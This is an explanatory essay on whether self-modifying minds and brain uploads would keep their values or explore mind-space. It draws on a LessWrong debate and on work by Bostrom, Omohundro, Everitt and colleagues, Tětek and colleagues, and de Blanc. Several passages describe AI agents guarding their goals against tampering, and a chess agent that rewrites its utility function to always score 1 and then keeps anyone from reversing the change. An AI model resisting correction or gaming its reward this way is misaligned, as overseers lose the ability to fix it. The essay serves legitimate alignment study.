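# Would Self-Modifying Minds Explore Distant Regions of Mind-Space? Value Preservation, Exploration and the Diversity of AI Populations

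## The question and the exchange that framed it

A self-modifying mind is one that can deliberately change its own values, beliefs, character or workings. People already do this in a small way when they take up meditation or train themselves out of a bad temper, but the work is slow and often fails. A mind that ran as software could in principle edit itself directly, save earlier versions of itself and make copies. It might use these abilities to protect its current beliefs and values, accepting only changes that serve them, or it might become curious and change itself to find out what it is like to be someone very different.

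The choice has larger effects once minds are easy to copy. Copies of one mind start out with the same tastes and reluctances, so a trait that would be a quirk in one person could determine the make-up of a whole population. A million copies of a mind that would never change its religion may all keep that religion, while copies of a mind that likes novelty might diverge.

### Mind-space and its maps

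Writers on this subject picture the set of all possible minds as a space, called mind-space, in which similar minds lie close together. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sketched a map of it in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on the site Read the Sequences. All humans fit into one tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much from one another. Around the dot lies an ellipse of transhuman minds, which may be far smarter than any human but would still be people in roughly the ordinary sense. A wider region holds posthuman minds, meaning everything that a transhuman might grow up into. These regions all lie within a sphere of minds in general, which also includes artificial intelligences too odd to count even as posthuman. Yudkowsky places the sphere inside a still larger space of optimization processes, partly to make room for natural selection,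 which produces complex designs although few people would recognise it as a mind.

The map has no scale, and Yudkowsky mainly wanted it to show that artificial intelligences do not form a natural group. The enzyme ATP synthase is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria, because evolution conserves parts on which many other parts depend. Two AI designs need not share any such inheritance, and could differ from each other more than a human differs from a petunia. *Mind design space is wide*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, concludes that the answer to most questions about what an AI would do may be that it depends on the design of that particular mind.

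The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly describes human minds as a "small and fairly tight cluster" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His examples are the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem very different only because people judge difference by comparing humans with one another. Their brains would show the same layered cortex and types of neuron, and an observer comparing them might not be able to tell whose was whose. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a difference that looks small can matter a great deal to how a brain functions.

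This affects what "distant" means. Going from lifelong atheism to devout belief feels like an enormous change to the person who makes it, but on Bostrom's map it is a short distance within the human cluster. A mind whose only final goal was to count grains of sand would be far away.

Bostrom treats intelligence and final goals as two axes along which possible minds can vary more or less freely, so almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. But he notes an exception for minds that can modify themselves, because an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Knowing which minds could exist therefore doesn't settle what a self-modifying mind would become, since some possible minds would quickly change themselves.

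### Three kinds of change

Distance on the map also doesn't show what kind of thing has changed. A mind can change its experiences and beliefs, as when it learns a language, loses a friend or comes to believe in God. It can change its core values, which are the things it wants for their own sake rather than as a means to something else. Someone who wants money only to look after their children has the children's welfare as a core value, and would give up the money without regret if it stopped helping. A mind can also change its basic workings, such as how its memory operates, how fast it thinks or its cognitive architecture.

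An agent could move far through mind-space while keeping its core values, and Bostrom's paper gives some reason to expect that this would happen. An intelligent agent, he writes, will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more. Advanced software agents might also swap memories, download skills and radically alter their own architecture and personality, all without changing their final goals. He imagines a population of such agents as a "functional soup" with few lasting persons in it, where it might make more sense to tell individuals apart by their final goals than by their bodies, memories or personalities. His argument that agents have a reason to preserve their goals, which he calls goal-content integrity, applies only to final goals.

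So the claim that a mind would "stay as it is" could be true of its values and false of nearly everything else about it. Some changes are hard to classify as changes in values or in workings. Religious conversion changes beliefs, but for many converts it also changes what they want for its own sake. Becoming more stubborn makes a mind less willing to accept later changes, and which kind of change that is probably depends on the mind.

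### How the question came up

Readers of a blog post put the question in an unusually definite form during an informal argument. In the post, *The Impact of Running People on Computers*, Kaufman (2013) considered what would follow if someone could scan a human brain at very high resolution and "run" it on a computer, which is usually called whole brain emulation or uploading. He thought the technology was a long way off but saw no reason it should be impossible.

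Kaufman's main point was that backups would do much more than protect people from accidents. One could save a person at their creative best and run that version repeatedly on new problems. One could also tell some copies that an uncertain assumption is true and others that it is false, and let each group think without the burden of doubt. In an experiment on education or motivation, the treatment and control groups could be copies of the same person. He credited most of these ideas to a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman on emulation and "superorganisms".

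An uploaded person is a useful test case for self-modification because its starting point is fairly clear. Bostrom points out that a digital mind made from a human template might inherit the template's motivations, though uploading or later enhancement could corrupt them. If the copying went well, the upload would start inside the human dot, with ordinary human values and far better tools for leaving it than any human has had.

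Kaufman's post also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum, under the title "The impact of whole brain emulation". One commenter there proposed that copies of the mathematician John von Neumann could each study one field and together outdo the world's specialists. Another objected that unlimited copying would reduce the variety of people, and doubted that anyone would want to live for a vast stretch of time among billions of copies of themselves, billions of von Neumanns and almost nobody else. Someone replied that a few centuries of living would make one's own copies different enough to be good company.

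The worry also had a practical side. In a separate part of the discussion, readers compared a thousand people who think for a million years with a hundred million people who think for ten, the same number of person-years. One reader called it a toss-up, reasoning that people get stuck in their ways and that a thousand starting points might all lead to dead ends that one lucky thinker among a hundred million would avoid.

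For some time, the two commenters traded intuitions about copies. The one who feared sameness thought that people differ a great deal, and that books, films and ideas would soon grow dull if they all came from near-identical minds. The other found it implausible that existing humans are fundamentally different minds, and said that anyone who wants the company of such minds should create some.

### D, H and two estimates

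To make the disagreement more concrete, the commenter who was happy to live among copies defined two sets. D is the part of mind-space that a single founder, the person from whom all the copies come, and the founder's descendants could move into or through. Descendants include copies, copies of copies, and whatever they turn themselves into. H is the part of mind-space that any human could move into or through.

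Both agreed that H is larger than D but disagreed about the ratio H/D. The commenter who had proposed the definitions put it below 2, which means that one person's copies could together reach more than half of what all of humanity could reach. The other put it above 100, and possibly far higher, which means that any one person's copies could reach less than a hundredth. Neither offered a way to measure the size of a region of mind-space, and both presented their figures as intuitions.

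The two commenters used H narrowly. Their examples were religions, griefs and temperaments that real people have had. Read literally, H could extend well beyond Yudkowsky's dot, since a human with good enough tools might become transhuman or stranger.

### The case for stability

The commenter with the high estimate argued that if Yudkowsky was right about "FAI", the values and desires a self-modifying mind starts with should narrowly limit where it can end up. FAI is short for Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* sets out the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent artificial mind would need. The commenter reasoned that an upload's values would keep its descendants out of whole areas of human mind-space that copies of somebody else might enter freely.

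The commenter next raised continuity of identity, expecting that uploaded people would care about remaining themselves. Otherwise there would be little point in uploading oneself rather than emulating some random human-like mind. The commenter also argued that some states of mind are reached through experiences nobody would choose. A parent who loses a child, for example, may after years of grief develop a kind of inner strength that perhaps cannot be gained any other way. The commenter could not imagine any mind putting itself through such an experience to explore more of mind-space.

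Beliefs could rule out regions of mind-space in the same way. The commenter thought an atheist would never deliberately become a theist just to feel the emotions that go with faith and reach the states that only believers reach. The commenter guessed that this one refusal would rule out at least half of all the states a normal human can reach, including some that have produced a great deal of music, art and literature. It would also rule out the state of a former believer who has lost their faith. Any mind probably has dozens or hundreds of convictions as basic as this one. The commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that he did not want to change his name, and did not want to become a person who would want to change it.

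The commenter expected a mind surrounded by copies of itself to become more static than it would among different minds. People mostly change their minds when they meet somebody intelligent who sees the world differently. A million copies of one mind who talk mainly to each other would seldom have that experience, and social pressure might fix their shared beliefs in place.

The last mechanism was competition, which the commenter had raised before the discussion of D and H began. If copies drifted apart over the centuries and competed for computing resources, the more competitive variants would wipe out the less competitive ones, leaving only a narrow range of what the founder could have become.

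### The case for exploration

The other commenter replied to the example of the lost child that they would not arrange the death of their own child. But they could easily imagine going through the experience with some kind of simulated person, if material scarcity were over and they had a reasonable chance of learning something worthwhile. They could also easily imagine taking up various forms of theism, atheism and former theism for a while, and curiosity would be enough reason to do either.

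Much of this depended on the changes being temporary. An excursion is a self-modification that a mind means to undo, and it takes much less courage than a conversion. When the first commenter asked whether someone so flexible would agree to become a rigid person, who might then refuse to change back, the reply was an enthusiastic yes, provided that an alarm was set to end the change. It would be frightening in an enjoyable way, like a more serious roller coaster.

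Copies make experiments of this kind easier. The blog Cold Takes suggests that a digital person could have a copy try meditation, perhaps for several years and at higher speed, and see how the copy liked the results. The commenter in the LessWrong exchange went further and argued that copies would tend to spread out of their own accord, because they would have little reason to take a path that another copy was already exploring. If the technology did not allow a return, the commenter would refuse to become rigid as the only one of their kind, but might agree to it if a million others existed.

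The commenter conceded that competition, by constantly purging variants, would keep variation low at any given moment. But the commenter argued that if variety is as valuable as both of them believed, scarcity should make it more valuable still, which might help some otherwise uncompetitive variants survive.

### Two founders

The commenter who expected exploration wrote that both of them were probably projecting. By this account, the other person predicted that copies would stay close to a norm because they could not imagine a mind that would choose such extreme experiences. The commenter could imagine one easily, and so predicted that copies would cover most of the available space. They allowed that the other person's prediction might well be better for the copies of an arbitrary person, and that they themselves might just be an outlier.

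Yudkowsky warns against this habit in his essay. People who think they know what any mind would or wouldn't do have usually imagined themselves in its place, so their answer is reliable at most for their own mind. Among minds whose make-up fits into a trillion bits, a claim that all minds do something has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does it has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky advises predicting what a mind will do from its particular make-up.

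A population of copies has its founder's make-up, at least to begin with. The two commenters may each be right about their own descendants. If so, one commenter's descendants would stay close to their founder in mind-space, and the other's would not.

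## Why a mind would keep its present values

The commenter who expected copies to stay near their founder relied partly on an argument that AI theorists had developed for machines. A mind deciding whether to change its values can judge the change only by its present values.

Suppose a mind wants above all to protect a certain forest, and could edit itself to want houses instead. It first predicts what it would do in each case. If it keeps its values, it will guard the forest for years, and if it makes the edit, it will probably cut the trees down for timber. It still cares about the forest when it compares these futures, so it prefers the one with the trees and declines the edit. The edited mind might be delighted with its houses, but the present mind gives that no weight because it doesn't yet care about houses. A mind that wanted houses would decline the opposite edit for the same reason.

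In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argues that an advanced AI system will protect its goals against change, because it is more likely to reach them if its future versions keep working towards them. He calls this a "drive", meaning a tendency that a system will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. He also reasons that a goal-seeking system will try to improve itself, and that a self-improving system will try to be clear about its goals. His example in a talk, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), is a chess program that should also play checkers. Before it acts, it has to settle how much weight each game gets, which it can do with a utility function that gives every outcome a number according to how desirable it is.

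Bostrom gives much the same argument but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people fill in tax returns to avoid trouble, without having a drive to do so. On his account, a mind only has to plan ahead and notice that it is more likely to get what it wants if it still wants it later, even if it feels no attachment to its values or fear of losing them. He thinks the motive to keep one's values is in a sense more basic than the motive to survive. A software agent that can copy itself exactly has little reason to care whether one particular copy lasts, provided that something with its goals does. For humans, survival seems more basic, but only because it is usually one of the things they want for its own sake.

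The argument is still standard. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists preserving one's final goals among the commonly suggested aims that would help with almost any purpose. Its example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips and would, by default, try to stop anyone from tampering with that goal.

### When changing a goal serves it

Bostrom describes several situations in which a mind might deliberately change its final goals, and some of them could be common in a society of minds that deal with one another.

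An agent that nobody trusts will miss out on good deals, so it could make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. Similarly, a mind that blackmailers can exploit might edit itself to hate giving in more than it hates anything they could threaten, and make sure they know it. If the threats stop, the mind does better by its original values. But the hatred stays even if it later becomes a nuisance, because the mind will now judge any proposal to remove it by values that include that hatred.

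An agent may also change its goals to please or spite other agents who have preferences about what it wants. Or it may want to be a certain kind of agent, such as one moved by compassion, and change its goals to become one. If part of its utility function takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision, the agent may do better to delete that part. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a mind whose picture of the world changes may have to restate its goals in new terms. Someone who cared about people's souls and then stopped believing in souls would face this problem.

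In all of these cases the mind still judges the change by its present values and approves of it, so the cases are more applications of the argument than failures of it.

Parenthood is harder to reconcile with value preservation. Bostrom imagines someone who decides to have a child, expecting to come to value it for its own sake, though they don't yet particularly value their future child or even like children. This person knowingly chooses a change in their core values. Bostrom suggests that they might have wanted all along to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or that they might want the experiences and social role of a parent, which they can't have without the change. He also suggests that people often seem happy to let their values drift because they don't know precisely what their values are.

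These explanations are plausible, but they make the argument hard to test on people. When someone deliberately changes a core value, we can nearly always suppose that they had another value that gave them a reason to change it. So we can predict little about a human founder from the argument until we know what the founder wants, including what they want to be like.

### Three ways to value the future

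In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked when the argument would hold. At each step in their model, an agent acts in the world and chooses its utility function for the next step, which can be the one it already has. It then receives an observation from the world. The utility function scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. The scores depend only on what happens in the world, so modifying itself does not directly lower the agent's score.

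Such an agent's behavior depends on whether it scores future events by its present utility function or by the one it will have when they happen, and on whether it takes into account that an edited version of itself would act differently. Everitt and colleagues define three types of agent based on these differences.

| Type of agent | Value it gives to an action at step t |
|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Eᵢ [ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ) ] |
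| Ignorant | Eᵢ [ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) ] |
| Realistic | Eᵣ [ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) ] |

Here hₖ is the history of the world up to and including step k, and the sum runs over all steps k from the present step t onwards. The agent's present utility function is uₜ, and uₖ₊₁ is the one it will have chosen by the end of step k. E is an expected value, an average over possible futures weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. An agent calculates Eᵢ by assuming it would keep choosing as it does now, whatever edits it made, and Eᵣ by predicting what the edited version would do.

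Suppose γ is 0.99, so a perfect score of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the maximum. Suppose also that an agent will earn 80 by its present utility function if it keeps its values. If it instead adopted a new function that scores every outcome 1, it would earn 100 by the new function. But it would stop making an effort, and its later actions would earn only 5 by its present function.

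| Type of agent | Expects from keeping its values | Expects from changing them | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 80 | 100 | Changes |
| Ignorant | 80 | 80 | Either |
| Realistic | 80 | 5 | Keeps its values |

The hedonistic agent scores the future by the values it will have then, so it compares 80 with 100 and changes. Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than adopt a utility function that gives everything the top score. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it rewrite its utility function to return 1 in every situation. After that, it only has to make sure nobody changes the function back. They write that, in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its scores.

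The ignorant agent judges by its present values but assumes it will still act on them after the edit. Both options look worth 80, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties. If it makes the edit, it gets 5 instead of the 80 it expected. An agent could make this mistake without being stupid in general. Everitt and colleagues note that it is logically possible for even an agent with an accurate model of self-modification to use the ignorant formula when it plans.

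The realistic agent compares 80 with 5 and refuses. The proof that it always behaves like this works one step at a time. Suppose the agent now chooses as well as possible by its original utility function. If a successor would choose worse after at least one of the observations that might come next, handing over to it would lower the expected total, so the agent rejects that successor. Any successor it accepts must therefore also choose as well as possible by the original function, and will be just as careful about its own successor.

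The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had already proved a similar result in 2012. He showed that a self-modifying agent has at least one best policy under which it never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this guarantee is limited, because the agent might follow another policy that it rates equally highly. Hibbard's result holds even for ignorant agents. The ignorant agent in the example has a policy worth 80 under which it never modifies itself, and another, which it also values at 80, under which it ruins itself. The newer theorem covers every best policy of a realistic agent. Such an agent might still rewrite its code to run faster, but its choices will remain as good by the original measure.

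The theorem assumes that the agent knows what its edits will do, so it doesn't rule out changing values by mistake. It also applies only to agents that plan in the realistic way, and people don't always do that. Someone who takes a drug to feel content with a life they now despise is reasoning hedonistically, and someone who accepts a job without considering how ten years of it will change them is closer to the ignorant agent. An uploaded person would still have these habits, so whether they kept their present values would depend on how they plan as well as on what they value.

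### Staying the same person

People also resist change to preserve their identity, which has little to do with what their successors would achieve. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats personal identity as a matter of degree, based on similarity to the writer's current self. The writer's self from five minutes ago is closer than the one from five years ago, and both are much closer than Mike, an imagined middle-aged farmer in Iowa. The writer thinks that becoming Mike and losing every trace of the old self would be almost as bad as death, even though Mike is happy. The writer doesn't want to keep every feature of their present mind for life, but avoids long-term mind-altering substances out of worry about even small losses of identity.

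The argument from identity and the argument from values often support the same choice, but not always. The mind that wants to protect a forest would gladly turn into Mike if Mike were better at protecting forests. A person who wants to remain themselves might refuse, even if they cared about the forest too. The arguments also differ over an edit that removes somebody's concern for their children but leaves their memories, humour and habits intact. The argument from values gives a very strong reason to refuse this edit, but the argument from identity gives a fairly weak one, because the result would still resemble the old self in most ways.

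If "staying like me" counts as one of the things a mind wants, the argument from identity becomes part of the argument from values, and the realistic formula applies to it as well. But this only works for minds that do want it, and Bostrom notes that designers could build artificial agents that place no value on their own survival. A human upload probably would want to stay recognisably the same person, as the LessWrong commenter expected. Concern for identity might then keep it near its starting point more effectively than its other values would, because it would have a reason to avoid any large move through mind-space, whatever the move would achieve.

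It may be less good at stopping small moves, because the post measures similarity against the current self, which changes. A person who would never agree to become Mike overnight might get most of the way there over a few centuries without objecting to any single step.

A reader of the post raised a different problem. Suppose a species had no sense of humour, or no capacity for love, and somebody invented one. Many of its members would probably see no value in the new feeling, and the reader was convinced they would be wrong. The writer answered that the species would merely have different values, and that nobody could show it to be objectively mistaken. The argument from values doesn't depend on who is right, because members who judge by what they now care about will turn the new feeling down, even if they would have loved it once they had it.

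### Whether beliefs get the same protection

The argument from identity applies to the beliefs a person considers part of who they are. A lifelong atheist might feel that a devout version of themselves would be somebody else.

The argument from values gives a mind no reason to keep its beliefs for their own sake, and often gives it a reason to change them. False beliefs lead to bad plans, so an agent that cares about its goals will want to learn. In the standard formal model that Bostrom cites, the value of a piece of information is how much more the best decisions would achieve with it than without it. This is never negative, since an agent can always ignore what it has learned. Everitt and colleagues leave open what would happen if an agent could edit its beliefs directly, because they assume, mainly for technical reasons, that an agent's edits to itself don't change its beliefs about the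 world.

The atheist in the LessWrong exchange faces a harder choice, because the proposal is to adopt a belief they think is false. The argument from values counts against this only indirectly, because the atheist expects that as a believer they would sometimes make bad decisions, such as giving their savings to a church, which they now think would be a waste. How much this matters depends on what the believer gets to decide. Bostrom makes a similar point about people whose beliefs break the rules of probability. A bookmaker could offer such a person a set of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Someone who never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, loses little by being inconsistent.

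If an atheist's copy spent a month as a believer inside a closed simulation, with no access to the atheist's bank account, the atheist might lose little that they value beyond the month. The argument from values is therefore much weaker support than it first seems for the stability commenter's guess about how much a refusal to try theism would rule out.

People have a stronger reason not to change a belief when their values are tied to it. A person who values honesty for its own sake may think it wrong to make themselves believe something they now consider false, even for an hour. A devout person who considers faith a duty may feel the same about a month of atheism. Both would see the change of belief itself as a loss, even if it led to no bad decisions.

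### What a mind could change and still keep its values

Much of a mind can change while its core values stay the same, so the argument from values rules out fewer states than it seems to. A mind could lose its fear of heights or spend a year in deep melancholy and still want the same things for their own sake.

In the example of the bereaved parent, the argument from values explains why a loving parent will not harm their child to learn what grief is like. The parent's values rule out the harm but not grief itself, which is compatible with loving the child and usually follows from it. If a mind could come to know grief without anybody dying, its love for its child would be no reason to refuse.

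However, a change that leaves a mind's values alone can still be a poor use of time, depending on what the mind wants. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible gains nothing from a year of melancholy and loses a year of production. It would turn down nearly every change except those that made it better at making paperclips. Agents also explore in the ordinary sense, by trying unfamiliar actions to see what happens. Everitt and colleagues point out that agents need some of this exploration to avoid getting stuck with a wrong picture of the world, but that the usual methods, such as occasionally acting at random, tend to lower expected utility. A realistic agent might therefore modify itself to stop exploring.

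The starting values of an agent like this would narrowly limit where it could end up, as the LessWrong commenter thought. A human upload's values are less demanding. It cares about certain people, some projects and principles, and perhaps novelty for its own sake, but it isn't trying to maximize a running total, so spending an afternoon on something else isn't a loss. It could keep all of those values and still explore a large part of the states other humans can reach. It would mainly avoid states in which it would betray the things it cares about most, or risk never caring about them again.

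### Whether reason forbids dropping a goal

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a rational mind would not simply abandon a goal. The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality rules this out. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as they define means-rationality. Bostrom's argument can rely only on means-rationality, because he allows an intelligent agent to have almost any goal, however pointless.

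Their example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever somebody presents it to her. Nobody offers her any on Monday, and that night she abandons the goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. The three philosophers argue that she never failed to take the means to a goal she had, because she had already dropped the goal when she refused the cake. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and claim only that an agent is not irrational for dropping one.

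Readers on LessWrong objected to this when Southan posted the paper there. One adapted another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it. The reader argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and can see that she is about to prevent one. The paper's answer is that setting oneself up to fail is normally irrational, but not where the missing means is the goal itself, since the failure only comes once the goal has gone. The reader was not persuaded and held that irrationality consists in neglecting a necessary means to what one wants, which Marian does on the first day, whatever happens on the second.

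Another reader thought the objection works only for very short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions would each produce ten paperclips, and one would also make the agent want cakes instead from then on. An agent that cares only about the next batch has no reason to prefer either action, but one that cares about its lifetime total will avoid the action that changes its goal, because it would then stop making paperclips. Southan replied that the objection doesn't depend on short-sightedness, because an agent could foresee all the missing paperclips and still regard them as irrelevant to a future in which it no longer wanted any.

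Several readers felt that an agent like that doesn't really have a goal, or has one without the force of a desire. One compared it with Gandhi's desire to avoid murder, which would make him resist any change that might turn him into a murderer. Southan found it plausible that AI systems will have such self-protecting preferences, but said the paper makes only the narrower claim that instrumental rationality alone gives no reason to expect a mind to keep its goals.

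In the earlier example, the dispute is about whether the 5 should count. The realistic agent counts it because it scores the whole future by its present values. Everitt and colleagues show what follows if an agent plans this way. They don't try to show that every rational agent must, so their theorem and the timing objection can both be correct.

Whether a mind would protect a desire depends on whether it wants the thing even if the desire later fades. Someone may want to visit Japan next year, but only if they still feel like it then. If the wish fades, they have lost nothing, so they wouldn't do much to keep it. The same person wants their daughter to be safe next year whether or not they still care about her, and would be horrified by a pill that took the concern away. Most people have many desires of each kind. An uploaded person would probably protect their love for their daughter very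 carefully and let many tastes and ambitions come and go.

Other philosophers have questioned the wider family of arguments that includes this one. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, such as whether making the goal more likely to be achieved is enough. J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test whether desire preservation and the other supposedly universal means would serve agents with randomly chosen desires.

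*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that when an agent has several goals, staying alive may help with one of them but need not help with all of them taken together. Whether it does depends largely on what the goals are and how much weight each has. The same is true of keeping a value. A person who values both blunt honesty and a long marriage may find that the honesty is slowly ruining the marriage. If they could edit themselves, they might decide to care a little less about being blunt because they already value the marriage.

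## How values can shift without being chosen

A mind could refuse every change to its values that it disapproves of and still end up wanting things its earlier self would have rejected. It might misjudge what an edit will do, or learn something about the world that leaves an old goal without a clear meaning. It might also start out unsure what it values and work that out as it goes, as most people do.

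### Errors of judgement

The proof that a realistic agent never accepts a worse successor assumes that the agent always finds the best option. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when it sometimes doesn't. The paper uses the model of Everitt and colleagues, but its agent is an "ε-optimizer", which may choose a plan whose expected total utility is up to ε below the best possible.

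The agent can rewrite itself completely at any step, its modifications have no direct effect on the world, and no human operator can step in to correct it. Tětek and colleagues then look at the agent at some later step t and ask how much it will lose from then on, by the original utility function, compared with the best it could do. They use this loss as a stand-in for misalignment. On average, with γ again as the discount factor, it can be as large as

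min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹ , 1 / (1 − γ) )

The second term is the maximum possible loss. The first comes from discounting. A loss of size δ that begins at step t counts at step 1 as only γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent's first decision can be wrong by up to ε, so it may accept any later loss for which γᵗ⁻¹δ is no more than ε. The later the loss begins, the larger it can be without exceeding this limit.

Suppose γ is again 0.99, for a maximum total of 100, and ε is 1. The first decision can then waste 1% of what the agent could achieve. A more impatient agent with a γ of 0.9 has a maximum of 10, and an ε of 0.1 gives it the same 1% error. The bound then allows these losses, as a share of the maximum:

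| Step | Largest loss, γ = 0.99 | Largest loss, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 1.01% | 1.11% |
| 3 | 1.02% | 1.23% |
| 4 | 1.03% | 1.37% |
| 11 | 1.11% | 2.87% |
| 45 | 1.56% | 100% |
| 101 | 2.73% | 100% |
| 231 | 10.1% | 100% |
| 460 | 100% | 100% |

The first few modifications hardly matter, and a mind that checked itself after each one would find little wrong. But the permitted loss grows exponentially, and faster in an agent that cares less about the future.

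Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that does about this badly. It has two possible actions, one that always scores 1 and one that always scores 0, and at every step it replaces itself with a new version. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 1, every version up to step 459 takes the good action and every later version takes the bad one. Judged from step 1, this plan loses slightly less than 1 point out of 100, but by the original values it loses everything from step 460 on. In the same model, an ε-optimizer that can't modify itself never falls more than ε short of the best possible score, because it is equally competent at every step.

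Limited knowledge has a different effect. Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. With γ at 0.99, an agent whose beliefs are off by a thousandth at each step could lose up to 18 points out of 100, but this limit is the same at step 460 as at step 1. The agent chooses perfectly given its mistake, so it never accepts a successor that it judges to be worse. Its successors inherit the mistake without adding to it. If its utility function is off by up to 0.005 for every outcome, the agent loses at most 1 point, however many times it rewrites itself.

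So it might be safer to give editing tools to a mind with a slightly wrong idea of what it wants than to one that knows exactly what it wants but sometimes chooses carelessly. An uploaded person would probably have both faults.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would do so badly. The agent in their construction concentrates all of its error where discounting gives it the least weight, whereas ordinary mistakes would be more scattered and might partly cancel out. An agent that cared only about its discounted total would also never lose more than ε by its own measure. The result matters when an agent discounts the future only because planning far ahead is too difficult.

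People are often in that situation. Someone who makes themselves a little more ruthless to get through a hard year at work probably hasn't asked what the more ruthless person will agree to next, or what that person's successor will agree to in thirty years. Digital error correction could protect an uploaded mind's files from accidental damage, but it wouldn't undo a bad decision the mind made on purpose. Knowing that one is fallible may not help much either, because, as Tětek and colleagues point out, an agent in their model would think about its own fallibility with the same faulty judgement.

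### When a goal no longer fits the world

A mind could learn that the world doesn't contain what it wants, even if it never made a bad decision. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that understands the world through classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, so its new model of the world may not mention them at all. It can't tell how good a situation is until it works out what its goal means in the new model. A model of what the world contains is called an ontology, and de Blanc calls this problem an ontological crisis.

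The argument from values is little help here, because the agent's present values are defined in terms of its old physics and don't determine how to evaluate situations described in terms of the new one. The agent could refuse to learn the new physics, but its plans would then rest on a theory it has good reason to think is wrong.

One solution is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, since its senses stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world, and its perceptions are only a proxy for those effects. An agent that cared only about the reading on its thermometer might tamper with the thermometer.

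He proposes instead that the agent translate its values by giving each state in the new model the value of the old state or states it most resembles. To find these resemblances, the agent looks for the mapping that lets each model simulate the other as closely as possible. With a good mapping, it can translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action would do, and translate the result back, and the answer will be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

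De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. His program searched for the best mapping between the old and new positions, running ten times from random starting points. The best result matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, and each position next to an end with its old counterpart. The new middle position had no counterpart, and the mapping split it almost evenly between the two old inner positions. The agent still wants only the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

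The same mapping would have preserved a different goal less well. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left. It would still give that position full value, but it would now give the middle position about half as much. The agent would have acquired this new, weaker desire without deciding to, because the world turned out to have one more position than it had thought.

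The search also found several mappings that were better than any close to them but not the best overall. Two copies of one mind that made the same discovery but started their searches from different points might therefore settle on different mappings and end up wanting slightly different things, even though both had tried to preserve the same goal.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states and would take too much computation for large ones. He notes that people go through ontological crises too, and that nobody has worked out what procedure they use. Someone who has tried to obey God and then loses their faith might decide that they had really been trying to be good, that they had been trying to belong to a community, or that none of it mattered. Each could be an honest interpretation of the old value, and they lead to very different lives.

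### Minds that outgrow their own design

In de Blanc's example, the agent's picture of the world changes, but it still plans and chooses as before. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, argues that in a growing mind even the ways of planning and choosing would change. He reasons that a highly capable mind must have some source of new knowledge, and that this source involves deep change. A lot of deep change means that many strong efforts to reach goals are acting on every part of the mind, so he expects no property, concept or piece of architecture to last unless something makes it last. If he is right, most things in such a mind don't survive, and anyone who wants it to keep a certain value has to know what kind of thing can.

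"Deep change" is the difficult term. In an earlier essay, *Endo-, dia-, para-, and ecto-systemic novelty* (2023), Benson-Tilsen distinguishes two kinds of new understanding. One kind fits in alongside what a mind already has; learning another word in a language one speaks would be a simple example. The other, which he also calls an ontological shift, consists of many shifts throughout the mind and alters how the whole mind works.

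Benson-Tilsen's example of apparent stability is a program that keeps a list of hypotheses and adjusts their probabilities as evidence comes in. The probabilities change constantly, but the rule for adjusting them doesn't. He thinks it would be a mistake to call that rule the program's permanent core. If the program became very capable, it might rewrite itself until it was reasoning with ideas other than those in the list labelled "hypotheses". The original rule would still be there, but it would no longer explain what the program was doing.

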